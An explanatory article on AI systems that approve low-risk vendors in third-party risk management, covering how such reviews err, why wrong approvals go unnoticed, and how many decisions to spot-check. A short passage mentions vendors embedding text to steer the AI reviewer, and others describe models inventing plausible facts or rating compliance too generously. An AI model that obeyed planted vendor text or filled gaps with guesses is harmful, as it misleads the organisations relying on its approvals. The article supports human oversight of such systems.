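# Spot-checking AI approvals of low-risk vendors: how many decisions to audit and how to find systematic bias

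## What does it mean for an AI to approve a vendor without review?

Third-party risk management is how an organisation assesses, approves and monitors its vendors, the outside companies (also called third parties or suppliers) whose products and services it buys or uses. A vendor often holds some of the organisation's data or connects to its systems, so a break-in at the vendor can expose the organisation's data. A security or procurement team therefore usually reviews a new vendor before anyone signs a contract. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now do part of this work, and some software companies sell systems that can approve a vendor with no person involved.

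An automatic approval takes effect without a person reviewing that particular decision. Automatic approval is most appealing for low-risk vendors, where a mistake should do little harm. An organisation that uses it still needs to know how often the system is wrong, and one way to find out is to have people check a sample of the decisions.

### One purchase, from request to renewal

Suppose a design team wants an online survey tool to ask customers about a new page layout, and someone on the team fills in a request form. At Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, the security team asks for the service's name, documentation links and purpose, the data it will store or process, and the person who will own it once it is approved (Wray and Giroux, *LLMs at Work*, 2024).

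The answer about data usually matters most because it largely determines the vendor's inherent risk, which is the harm the vendor could do, given its access and role, before accounting for its safeguards. Inherent risk determines the risk tier, which sets how closely the organisation examines the vendor. *Security Third Party Risk Management*, a procedure published by the software company GitLab, uses four colours to show how sensitive the data is, and the colour determines the tier.

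| Data the vendor receives | Inherent risk | Evidence GitLab asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Critical | Independent audit report or certificate, questionnaire, outside security rating, proof of penetration testing |
| Orange, cloud service | High | The same |
| Orange, other | Medium | Depends on the type of service |
| Yellow or green | Low | None |

Other schemes weigh more factors. According to Vanta's *Vendor Risk Scoring*, the company's compliance software assigns each vendor a set of attributes, such as the types of data it handles, and uses the highest attribute score as the vendor's overall score. The survey tool's score would depend largely on what customers type into it. The tool might fall in the lowest tier if it collects only anonymous votes on two layouts, but probably not if it collects names, email addresses and free-text complaints.

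If the tier calls for evidence, the reviewer collects it next. GitLab's reviewers prefer a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor describes a vendor's controls (safeguards such as limits on who can log in). A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report also includes the auditor's tests of whether they worked over a period. The reviewers check that the report covers the service GitLab is buying, that it is less than 12 months old, and that any failures the auditor found do not affect a control GitLab relies on. They do not accept a Type 1 report on its own for red data or for cloud services that hold orange data.

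Many organisations also send the vendor a long questionnaire. In a global survey reported in EY's *How AI navigates third-party risk in a rapidly changing risk landscape* (2025), 45% of respondents said their questionnaires had 101 to 200 questions, and another 36% said 201 to 350. Vendors can use AI to answer them. Vanta offers an optional setting that automatically approves AI-written answers unless the software has flagged a problem, so a reviewer may be reading answers that nobody at the vendor has read.

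The privacy policy should describe what the vendor does with personal data and who else receives it. For breach history, the reviewer can check news reports and rating services such as Bitsight, which GitLab uses to monitor its vendors' security from the outside. All of this evidence is indirect. Wray and Giroux point out that real proof would require testing the vendor's systems, which few vendors would allow and no security team has time for.

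The reviewer then approves the vendor, approves it with restrictions, refuses it, or refers the decision to someone more senior. At GitLab, when a vendor falls short, the security team writes up the problem for the employee who owns the purchase. That employee can either drop the purchase or accept the risk by giving a justification and a dated plan to fix the deficiency.

Approval also expires. GitLab's assessments last 12 or 24 months, depending on how critical the system is. If a new request comes in before then, an engineer checks it for material changes, such as a move from yellow to orange data or a new AI feature that brings in another company to process the data. The designers could easily start by using the survey tool for anonymous votes and add a field for email addresses six months later, and the tier that was correct at approval would then be wrong.

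### Who makes the decision

An AI can prepare the file, recommend a decision for a person to sign, or make the decision itself. Product names such as "agent" and "automation" tend not to make clear which of these a product does.

Whistic's *AI Can Analyze a Vendor. Agentic TPRM Can Run the Assessment* describes a product of the first sort. Whistic sells vendor-assessment software, and in summer 2026 it presented four AI agents that start an assessment when it falls due, collect the evidence, analyse it and write an executive summary. If the evidence is available, no routine human step is needed between the trigger and the summary. The customer's own reviewers then make the decision, and Whistic says that "Full AutoAssess is not auto approve". Vanta's agent and United Nations University's *Vanguard-MAS* also leave the decision to people. In *Vanguard-MAS*, several AI agents investigate a vendor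 in parallel, and people then review the result.

When an AI recommends a vendor and a person signs off, a lot depends on how much the person reads. In a 2024 experiment, Mercari selected vendors whose inherent risk seemed to justify a lighter review. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each vendor's public documents, answered 32 basic questions plus follow-ups, and gave each answer a confidence score. It then wrote a summary of risks and countermeasures, but did not issue a formal verdict. People still approved the service, but in most cases they read only the summary and opened the full report if something specific worried them. In the worked example that Wray and Giroux published, the confidence scores appear in the full report and in a separate listing, but not in the summary.

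Wray and Giroux reported that average staff hours per review fell by about half. Mercari had also changed its criteria and other parts of its process, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the AI. GPT-4o is also long out of date, so their account is more useful as evidence of how busy reviewers treat a machine's summary than of what current models can do.

The clearest examples of an AI that makes the decision itself come from ordinary purchasing. Pipefy, a workflow software company, advertises an *Automatic Approval Agent* that approves routine requests by itself. In the sample exchange on the agent's page, it receives 20 requests for cleaning supplies, approves 18, and passes two to a manager because they exceed a spending limit by ten Brazilian reais. Checking a spending limit is arithmetic, but deciding whether a survey company can keep customer data safe requires reading documents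 and judging them.

An organisation can also end up with automatic approvals without buying such an agent. In GitLab's flow chart, a request that involves only green or yellow data goes straight from classification to approval, with no security assessment. Although this is a rule and not an AI, nobody examines the vendor. Vanta's *Introducing Vendor Risk Management* promotes automatic risk levels partly as a way to identify vendors that may not need review "as often or at all".

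Under a rule like this, the tiering step decides the outcome, because a vendor placed in the low tier is approved. The tier rests on a few answers from the person who wants the tool, who may be in a hurry and may not know the difference between data classes. AI is starting to do this step too. Slides by Vinita Apte for the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) show a chain of agents in which the first checks the request and calculates inherent risk, before the low and medium cases are separated from the high and critical ones. Wolters Kluwer's *Where AI delivers value in third-party risk management* (2026) warns that an AI will go on to analyse a misclassified vendor using the wrong information. An organisation that checks its AI's approvals but never its tier assignments therefore misses the step that matters most for low-risk vendors.

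### How common automatic approval is

No public survey appears to show how many vendors AI approves without human review, although several cover the use of AI in third-party risk management. No named company appears to have published its own count either.

The surveys do show that AI of some kind is now common in the field. In June 2025, few respondents were using AI to assess third-party risk, according to CeFPro Connect's *AI Hype Meets Hard Truths in Third-Party Risk Management Revolution* (2025), a summary of a Deloitte survey. EY called adoption "still relatively low" the same year. The Ponemon Institute then surveyed 1,465 practitioners for ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), and 44% said they used AI. Of all respondents, 25% had adopted it partially and 19% fully, though even full adoption may leave the final approval to a person.

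KPMG's *Achieving resilience in third-party risk management* (2026), which surveyed 851 people in 2025, comes closest to measuring full automation. For single tasks, such as assessing potential risks or deciding how much investigation a vendor needs, 7% to 8% of respondents reported "fully automated, integrated systems". This is a loose upper bound on automated approval, since a system can automate the risk assessment without automating the approval. The survey's other numbers do not fit together well. KPMG states that 50% to 58% of respondents claim to use AI, yet in one of its charts only 13% to 15% say that they do not. KPMG, EY and ProcessUnity all sell services or software in this field.

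The boldest public forecast comes from Zip, which sells software that routes purchase requests through a company's approvers and launched more than 50 AI agents to help in June 2025. In *Introducing agentic procurement orchestration from Zip*, co-founder Cheng (2025) wrote that Zip had approved over 14 million requests in 2024. Cheng expected 58 million by 2026, with agents handling 30%, and more than a billion a year by 2030, with AI completing 90% "entirely". These figures cover all purchase approvals, including finance and legal as well as security, so even an accurate forecast would not give the share of vendor-risk decisions that AI handles.

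Zip has since published little that would test the forecast. In December 2025 Zip (2025) announced "26 million approvals completed", but did not make clear whether that was a one-year or cumulative total, and did not give the agents' share. In Procurement Magazine (2026), Zip's chief executive said customers had saved more than 800,000 hours and $59 million, again without saying who approved what. CPOstrategy's *Zip is delivering the first governed AI platform for finance and procurement* (2026) describes the company's next products more cautiously than the forecast did, as reviewing contracts, researching vendors and unblocking approvals "alongside the humans".

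### The case for and the case against

Supporters of automation first point out that few people are available to review vendors. In a survey of financial firms reported by ABA Banking Journal (2026), 63% had only one or two people dedicated to third-party risk, while 53% managed at least 300 vendors. ProcessUnity found that 63% of organisations need more than 40 staff hours for a single assessment, and that 64% of large ones take over four months to finish it. Those figures cover assessments in general, and a low-risk vendor presumably takes less time. Still, organisations cope by assessing only some of their third parties, 36% on average, and those they skip are mostly medium- and lower-risk. So for many low-risk vendors, if an AI doesn't read the file, realistically nobody will. KPMG's consultants add that perhaps 10% to 20% of vendors warrant a deeper look, and that effort spent on the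 rest leaves less for those few.

Human reviews are also uneven. Wray and Giroux thought manual assessments were likely to give inconsistent results, and Wolters Kluwer blames analysts who interpret the same information differently. UpGuard, which sells automation, says it applies the same logic to every vendor. These are plausible observations by people who work in the business, not measurements. Even Sharma, a critic and a risk and compliance manager writing in *Compliance Week*, grants that AI can make reviews faster and more consistent.

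Sharma's objection is about accountability. When a workflow clears a vendor, the company may be unable to name who judged the vendor acceptable, who decided what evidence was enough, or who was allowed to make an exception. Small design choices then become policy that nobody is responsible for. If a privacy check runs only when certain phrases appear in a contract, whoever chose the phrases has decided which vendors get one, perhaps without realising it.

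The other objection is that documents leave out context. Whistic says a final decision may depend on how much the business relies on the vendor, what the contract requires, which other safeguards make up for a weakness, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Wolters Kluwer gives the example of a supplier that meets every security requirement but carries unacceptable geopolitical risk, and of another whose weaknesses are tolerable because replacing it would be riskier. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026) divides the work similarly, with AI routing low-risk purchase requests and people choosing suppliers and handling high-value exceptions. Whistic and Wolters Kluwer may be right, but they sell tools for human reviewers and so have a commercial reason to keep those reviewers in place.

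The argument from context is strongest for vendors the business depends on. A survey tool that holds anonymous votes involves few trade-offs, and the context that matters is whether it belongs in the low tier at all. Sharma also points out that the same vendor can be a small risk in one use and a large one in another. The argument from accountability is harder to dismiss, but accountability doesn't require a person to review every file. A company can put a named person in charge of the rule, the standard of evidence and the exceptions, and Sharma accepts automation of fixed, predictable rules on roughly those terms. That person then has to know how often the rule gives the wrong result.

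### Terms for errors and checks

A wrong approval is the automatic approval of a vendor that a competent reviewer with the full evidence would have refused, restricted or escalated, whether or not harm follows. Approving a survey company with no working safeguards is wrong even if nobody ever breaks in, and a vendor that deserved its approval can still suffer a breach. A wrong refusal occurs when the system refuses or escalates a vendor that it should have approved, which makes the design team wait unnecessarily.

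Errors can also be random or systematic. A random error shares no cause with other errors. For example, the AI might misread a date in one badly scanned certificate but read the next scan correctly. A systematic error, or bias, has a single cause and recurs for vendors that share some feature. An AI that mistakes Type 1 reports for Type 2 reports will do so for every vendor that sends a Type 1. The consistency that supporters of automation value is a disadvantage here, because one misunderstanding affects every file the AI handles, whereas several human reviewers are less likely to share it.

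The overall error rate can be the same whether errors are random or concentrated in one group of vendors. Suppose 20 of 2,000 automatic approvals are wrong. If the errors are random, each approval has about a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever the type of vendor. If all 20 fall among 40 vendors that sent Type 1 reports, the overall rate is still 1%, but half of that group was wrongly approved.

In a spot check, a person reviews a selected automatic decision, either after it takes effect or just before. The audit rate is the share of automatic decisions that are spot-checked, so a company that checks 100 of its 2,000 automatic approvals has an audit rate of 5%. The rate is the same whether staff picked the 100 at random, took the first 100 of the year, or chose the ones that looked odd.

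## How do AI vendor reviews go wrong, and why can the errors stay hidden?

An AI that reviews vendors can make a mistake at any step between the request form and the verdict. Vanguard-MAS, which United Nations University built to vet its own vendors, is a useful example because the University has published how the system calculates its scores and which safeguards it has added. Most of the safeguards target a specific type of error. People at the University still make the final decision. A company that let a similar system approve vendors by itself would run the same risks without that human check.

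United Nations University also publishes caveats with the code. In August 2026 it summarised them as the limits of public evidence, the risk of confusing one company with another, the system's reliance on judgements by language models, and what its verdicts mean.

### How Vanguard-MAS scores a vendor

The system produces two scores and looks up the combination in a table. The impact score measures how much harm would follow if the product failed or an attacker got into it. It is a plain average of two numbers:

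impact = 0.5 × data sensitivity + 0.5 × service interruption

Data sensitivity depends mainly on the type of data, from public material up to passwords and health records. Service interruption depends on how central the product is to the organisation's work and how easily the organisation could replace it. A score below 0.40 counts as low impact, and 0.75 or more counts as high.

Because the impact score averages data sensitivity and interruption, a vendor can score low even when a data leak would be harmful. The University gives home addresses and location data a sensitivity of 0.65. Suppose a survey tool collects customers' addresses, but an outage would matter so little that interruption scores 0.1. The impact score is then 0.375, which is low.

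The capability score rates the vendor itself from 0 to 5. AI agents search the web for evidence on up to 33 topics, such as encryption or staff training, and compare it with two or three criteria per topic. A topic's score is the share of criteria with supporting evidence, multiplied by five, so evidence for two of three criteria gives 3.3. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to topics with more criteria. A score below 2.5 means low capability, and 4.0 or above means high.

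An earlier article by United Nations University gives the table that turns the two scores into an initial risk level.

| Vendor capability | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | High risk | High risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

Every entry in the low-impact column is "low risk", so what the agents learn about the vendor's security doesn't change the initial result for a low-impact product. The answers about data and outages decide that result. Later steps can still raise the risk rating, for instance if the system finds a lawsuit against the vendor or several serious criticisms.

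### Mistakes from the request form to the verdict

The person who fills in the form usually knows what they plan to send the vendor, but may not know what the product can access. For example, a marketing team could truthfully answer that it will give Buffer, a tool that schedules social media posts, only posts meant for the public. But Buffer also stores access tokens, digital keys that let it post from the company's accounts and stay valid for 60 days. The University rates this as high risk.

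In August 2026 the University changed its data question to cover what the vendor can access instead of what the requester intends to send. Another question covers features the organisation does not plan to use but has not switched off. Each classification also states the use it applies to, which should help if that use changes. The system can research the type of data by itself, so it depends less on the requester's memory. But the requester still supplies the answers about service interruption, which make up half the impact score.

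The AI may also collect evidence about the wrong company. Many products share a name with something else, such as a website template, and a search engine will return both. The AI may then attribute another company's data breach or security certificate to the vendor. Vanguard-MAS has a rule that lowers its confidence in a finding about a similarly named company, and the August version added a separate identity check that rejects such findings. It also discards pages that the vendor merely hosts for other people, which matters for a survey company because its servers hold so much text written by customers.

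Even evidence about the right company may be only the vendor's own claim. Vanguard-MAS gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1 and adds 0.2 if the finding comes from the vendor's website, which the University calls a "definitive source". It adds only 0.1 for security news. A claim that the vendor holds a certificate needs an authoritative source, but the vendor's website counts as one. In its fullest assessment mode, the system can keep a finding whose cited page loads but does not explicitly support the claim.

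However, the system also searches the wider web, and its "Devil's Advocate" agent looks for breaches, complaints and lawsuits. If a vendor claims to have a SOC 2 report and no outside source confirms it, the system flags the claim for review. Outside searches probably help most with well-known vendors. A small survey company gets little press coverage, so a search for criticism may find nothing even if its security is weak.

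Searches also fail for ordinary reasons, such as an outage at the search provider, and the effect depends on what the AI was looking for. A failed search for evidence of encryption leaves that criterion unverified and lowers the vendor's capability score. When a search for data breaches fails, the result looks the same as a clean record, which benefits the vendor. Vanguard-MAS now opens its report with a warning if every search has failed, but a run that lost only its breach searches would not trigger it. Vanguard-MAS also labels any step the user skipped, so that nobody reads the gap as "no risks found".

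Another mistake is to count an admission of weakness as a strength. A program that looks for words about patching, the routine repair of software flaws, could find one in the sentence "systems remain unpatched". Vanguard-MAS therefore attaches a list of disqualifying phrases to each criterion. The list covers only wordings that somebody thought of, so a language model also checks each piece of evidence against its criterion and rejects poor matches. In a sample log from the University, this check covered 14 criteria and rejected three. If the check breaks down, the original score stands. That may be tolerable when a person reads the report afterwards, but an automatic approver should stop and refer the vendor to a person.

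When no page gives a fact, such as the date of a vendor's last penetration test (a simulated attack), a language model can easily supply a plausible guess. To prevent this, Vanguard-MAS requires a source and an exact quotation for every criterion it marks as met. It turns the criteria it could not verify into questions for the vendor, which is sensible as long as someone sends them and waits for the answers.

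An AI vendor reviewer can look things up, so it should need to guess less often than a model that answers from memory. A company should still find out how its own system behaves when a document is missing.

Finally, the vendor wants to become a supplier and writes much of what the AI reads. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn in *AIReg-Bench* that companies could tailor their technical documents to get a favourable result from an automated assessment. A vendor might use phrases that the AI seems to reward or, more seriously, include text meant to steer the model rather than inform a human reader. The University's description of Vanguard-MAS lists no safeguard specifically against this. Evidence from outside the vendor should help because the vendor has less control over it.

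### Error rates in similar work

The University does not report how often Vanguard-MAS misjudges a vendor, and developers of commercial systems tend to describe their failures rather than give error rates. Anand (2026) recalls in *We tried to teach AI to assess vendor risk* that the first version built by Scrut, a compliance software company, "worked well on clean inputs and produced garbage on everything else". The closest measurements come from public funding and legal compliance.

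Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe a Portuguese programme that reimbursed people for energy-saving home improvements. It received about 80,000 applications, averaging 11 documents each. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted details such as the invoice amount, and the software compared them with what the applicant had typed. It marked matching items as needing no verification and sent mismatches to a reviewer. This resembles the clerical part of a vendor review, in which someone checks that a certificate is current and names the right company.

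The researchers tested the system on 200 applications with about 7,000 fields. It was accurate on 88% of the fields, and they judged that reviewers could skip the manual check on 76%. Many of the errors were trivial, such as a misspelling or a false alarm. Marques and colleagues describe missed discrepancies, the equivalent of wrong approvals, as rare.

Errors that are rare per field can still affect a fair number of applications, because each application has about 35 fields. If the system missed one discrepancy per thousand fields (a hypothetical rate), and each miss fell in a different application, about one application in 29 would contain a missed discrepancy, or some 2,800 across the whole programme. Vendor files also have many fields, so the accuracy per question that a supplier of AI reviews advertises doesn't show what share of approvals are wrong.

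The test also spread its 200 applications evenly over the types of home improvement, but 48% of the real applications were for heating and cooling and 0.5% were for water efficiency. The 88% is therefore not an estimate for the programme as a whole.

When the developers chose GPT-4o, they prioritized avoiding false alarms, which create extra work for reviewers. This was reasonable because people still made the funding decisions. A company that automates vendor approval will feel the same pressure, since a wrong refusal annoys a colleague straight away. But reducing false alarms can let more real problems through, and when approval is automatic, no person reviews the decision before it takes effect.

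*AIReg-Bench* tested judgement more than clerical matching. Marino and colleagues used an AI to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, some of which broke the European Union's AI Act. Three legal experts and ten language models rated each excerpt's likelihood of compliance from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer on most measures, came within one point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts. That is good agreement, although a single point can separate "unclear" from "probably fine".

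OpenAI's o3 mini showed a more worrying pattern, rating compliance above the experts' median on 54.2% of the excerpts (about 65) and below it on only 1.7% (two). An approver with that tendency would wrongly approve many vendors and wrongly refuse few. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better, but a company would have to test its own model to know whether it tends to rate compliance too high or too low.

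The experts did not agree closely with each other either. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and one excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Some disagreements between an AI and a reviewer are therefore about the standard, and a company that counts every disagreement as an AI error will overstate the error rate.

### One cause, many wrong approvals

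The model, its instructions and its sources of evidence are normally the same for every low-risk vendor, so a flaw in any of them produces a systematic error. o3 mini's generosity is one such flaw. Its errors would not average out over a thousand vendors, because nearly all of them go in the same direction.

The instructions given to the model are another shared cause of errors. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", its tendency to score above the experts shrank, but its scores matched theirs less well on the other measures. This one change of wording shifted the results for the whole set of documents. Replacing the model may not fix the problem, since different models can share errors, and a supplier's update may remove one systematic error and introduce another.

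A shared source of evidence can do even more damage, as the allegations against Delve illustrate. Delve sells software that automates compliance work and helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the company produced fake evidence and drafted auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without proper examination. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) repeats an allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Chio runs Coverbase, which sells vendor-assessment software, and so has something to gain if buyers stop trusting SOC 2 reports.

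Delve's founders deny the allegations, and The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that they called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". According to Inc., the company attributes the similarity between reports to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve says it never signed an audit report, and that one founder apologised in April for operational gaps and offered all customers free new audits. The AICPA, the American accountants' body behind the SOC 2 standard, has said that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. Neither the apology nor the AICPA's statement establishes that the allegations against Delve are true.

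Suppose a provider did behave this way, and 30 of a company's vendors had used it. The AI would open each vendor's report, find the right type, a recent date and no serious failures, and accept it. All 30 approvals would rest on worthless evidence. GitLab's lowest tier would not be affected, because GitLab asks those vendors for no evidence. Vanguard-MAS would be more exposed, because its light check for low-impact products includes basic certifications.

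A person who reread one of the 30 files would probably accept it too, because nothing in a single file looks wrong. The repetition becomes visible only when someone compares several vendors' reports. The reviewer could also check outside the file whether the audit firm is licensed and takes part in peer review, as the AICPA's notice raises. A spot check that only repeats the AI's reading of the same documents can't find this kind of error. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed certifications.

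### Why wrong approvals go unnoticed

A wrong refusal usually produces a complaint. A design team that is denied a survey tool, for example, will ask why, and someone will look at the file again. After a wrong approval, the team gets its tool and the vendor gets a customer, so neither has a reason to object.

The Portuguese programme shows how appeal rates can mislead. After it introduced AI, the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which Marques and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. That may be right for refusals, but applicants have little reason to appeal against a payment they should not have received, so the drop is almost no evidence about wrongly paid claims.

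Security incidents are a poor guide to which vendors were wrongly approved, because most badly secured vendors get through any given year without one and some careful vendors do not. In the earlier example, 20 of the company's 2,000 automatic approvals were wrong. If, for illustration, a sound vendor has a 1% chance of an incident in a year and a wrongly approved one has a 5% chance, the company should expect about 20 incidents at sound vendors and one at a wrongly approved vendor. The chance that none of the 20 wrongly approved vendors has an incident that year is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

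If the number of wrong approvals doubled to 40, the expected total would rise from 20.8 incidents to 21.6, while chance alone would commonly move it up or down by four or five. The company's incident log would therefore look much the same whether or not the AI's error rate had doubled. Errors are even harder to notice with low-risk vendors, because these vendors hold little that would draw attention if it leaked, and the company may never trace a leak to the vendor that caused it.

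Comparing the AI with past decisions has a related difficulty, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their main example, bail, the data contain outcomes ("labels") only for defendants whom a judge released, because nobody can observe whether the jailed defendants would have returned for trial.

Past vendor reviews have the same gap. For example, experienced reviewers may have turned down several survey companies after evasive phone calls that nobody recorded, while the companies they approved mostly caused no trouble. An AI tested on those approved companies will look excellent because the reviewers had already removed the bad ones. It may then approve the next evasive company, whose documents look just like those of the approved companies.

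Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that uses the differences between judges. They start with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, the group with the most known outcomes. An algorithm ranks these defendants by risk and selects the riskiest, whom it would jail, until its release rate equals that of a stricter judge. The algorithm has done better than that judge if the defendants it would still release failed to return to court less often than those the judge released. The comparison works only if the judges received similar cases, as they do when courts assign cases more or less at random.

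A company with one AI approver has no second, stricter approver to compare it with, and it may see too few incidents for any comparison. Unlike a bail court, however, the company can determine whether most decisions were right without waiting for an incident, by having a competent person re-examine the vendor and consider evidence the AI never saw.

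## How many approvals must people check to find a given error rate?

Re-examining a vendor takes staff time, so a company needs to know how many approvals it must check to get meaningful results. In the earlier example, the company's AI wrongly approves 20 of 2,000 vendors in a year, an error rate of 1% that the company doesn't know. If its reviewers pick approvals at random, their chance of finding a wrong one depends almost entirely on how many they check, and much less on what percentage of the total that is.

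### The chance of finding at least one

Assume for now that a reviewer recognises every wrong approval on sight. If a share p of the approvals is wrong, a randomly chosen approval is sound with probability 1 − p. Two are both sound with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the reviewers find something, so:

chance of finding at least one wrong approval = 1 − (1 − p)^n

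At a 5% audit rate, the company checks 100 approvals. If 1% of approvals are wrong, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the reviewers have about a 63% chance of finding at least one wrong approval.

Rearranging the formula gives n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p), the number of checks needed for a chosen probability P, where ln is the natural logarithm. A 95% chance of finding at least one error at a 1% error rate takes 299 checks. Election auditors use the same equation. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) gives the number of draws as ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − M/E), with the ratio M/E in place of p.

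The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it is based on an unlimited supply of approvals. In a year with 2,000 approvals, each sound one that reviewers check and set aside raises the error rate among the rest. If 20 of the 2,000 are wrong and the first 200 checked are sound, the error rate among the remaining 1,800 is 1.1%, up from 1%. Adjusting for this (the finite-population correction) cuts the requirement from 299 checks to 277 and raises the chance of finding at least one wrong approval in 100 checks from 63% to 64%.

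The table applies the corrected calculation to companies of three sizes, all with a 1% error rate.

| Approvals a year | Checks at a 5% audit rate | Chance of finding any wrong approval | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 10% | 155 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 64% | 277 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 296 | 1.5% |

If every company checks 5% of its approvals, the smallest learns almost nothing, while the largest checks over three times as many as it needs for this purpose. The smallest company has only two wrong approvals to find, so it may do better to check nearly all its approvals, or to pool several years of them if the AI and its instructions have not changed.

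Higher error rates take far fewer checks to detect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about work that AI helped to produce, to see whether any responsible person understands it. The paper calculates how many audits are needed to find at least one failure. The first three rows below come from the paper, and the last applies its formula to an error rate of 1%.

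| Failure rate | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a modest budget of 17 audits a quarter, because it gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of audits would fail. Looking for a failure rate that high is reasonable because their main worry is a widespread loss of understanding. A vendor team that also checked 17 approvals would have only a 16% chance of finding an error if 1% of its approvals were wrong. At lower failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues would rely more on warning signs to choose what to audit.

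They also assume random selection and independent failures. For vendor approvals, random selection matters more. If every approval in the year is equally likely to be picked, reviewers are as likely to find one of 20 errors with a shared cause as one of 20 unrelated errors. This isn't true if they take all 100 files from one week in March, because a fault that began in June can't appear in those files.

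### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers check 100 approvals and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%, and it would be even lower at higher error rates.

The general version is the rule of three. If n checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 1% after 300 checks with no errors, and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the company with 2,000 approvals checks 100 and finds no errors, the limit is about 3%, or 60 wrong approvals.

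Small samples in which no errors were found are common in work on AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that find research papers and extract their results for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. A separate agent audited the numbers extracted from 30 randomly chosen papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of the papers could still contain an extraction error, even if the auditing agent never misses one. The researchers also checked 30 papers by hand at each step, and sensibly call this "a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study".

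The error rate can be above zero even when 100 checks find no errors. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, makes the same point about car parts, where a supplier's perfect record doesn't guarantee that the next delivery is perfect. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After c good results in L trials, the chance that the next one is good is (c + 1)/(L + 2). With 100 sound approvals out of 100, this is 101/102, so the chance that the next approval is wrong is just under 1%. That is a best guess that depends on the starting assumption, whereas the 3% from the rule of three is a cautious upper limit.

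When reviewers find errors, they use the exact binomial interval instead of the rule of three. If they find two wrong approvals in 100, the estimated error rate is 2% and the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, or roughly 5 to 140 wrong approvals in the year. If the true rate were at the upper end, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, the sample would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time. If the company checked 1,000 approvals and found 20 wrong, the estimate would still be 2%, but the interval would shrink to between 1.2% and 3.1%.

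All of these limits describe the approvals the reviewers sampled from. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, shows why they can't certify the AI's current decisions without a further assumption. Deng studies systems that approve or block payments, where it may take weeks to learn whether a decision was right. Two companies could have identical audit records up to today, yet the AI's current decisions could all be right at one and all be wrong at the other. No calculation based on those records alone can therefore guarantee the current error rate.

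Deng's solution is to state in advance how fast the error rate could plausibly rise, multiply that by the average age of the evidence, and add the result to the limit. If a company assumes a rise of at most 0.2 percentage points a month, and its 100 clean checks are six months old on average, its limit goes from 3% to 4.2%. The assumption has to come from judgement or past experience, and a change of AI model could easily make it wrong.

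### When reviewers miss errors

Real reviewers let some wrong approvals through. Reviewer sensitivity, written s, is the share of wrong approvals that a checker recognises as wrong when shown them. A check now finds an error only if the approval is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p × s. The formula becomes:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

If a check catches a wrong approval only 60% of the time (s = 0.6, an illustrative value), 100 checks at a 1% error rate have about a 45% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 63% if checks caught every error. A 95% chance takes about 500 checks, or about 460 with the finite-population correction. The rule of three also becomes 3/(ns), so after 100 checks that find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 5% instead of 3%.

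False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the measured error rate. A reviewer who wrongly flags one in 100 sound approvals would report about one false error and 0.6 real ones in every 100 checks. Someone therefore needs to confirm each reported error before including it in the calculation.

A company usually doesn't know s. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) explains that without s, one inspector's counts can't determine the true defect rate, however many items the inspector examines. If a reviewer finds six wrong approvals in 1,000, that result fits equally well with a true rate of 0.6% and perfect sensitivity, 1% and a sensitivity of 0.6, or 2% and a sensitivity of 0.3.

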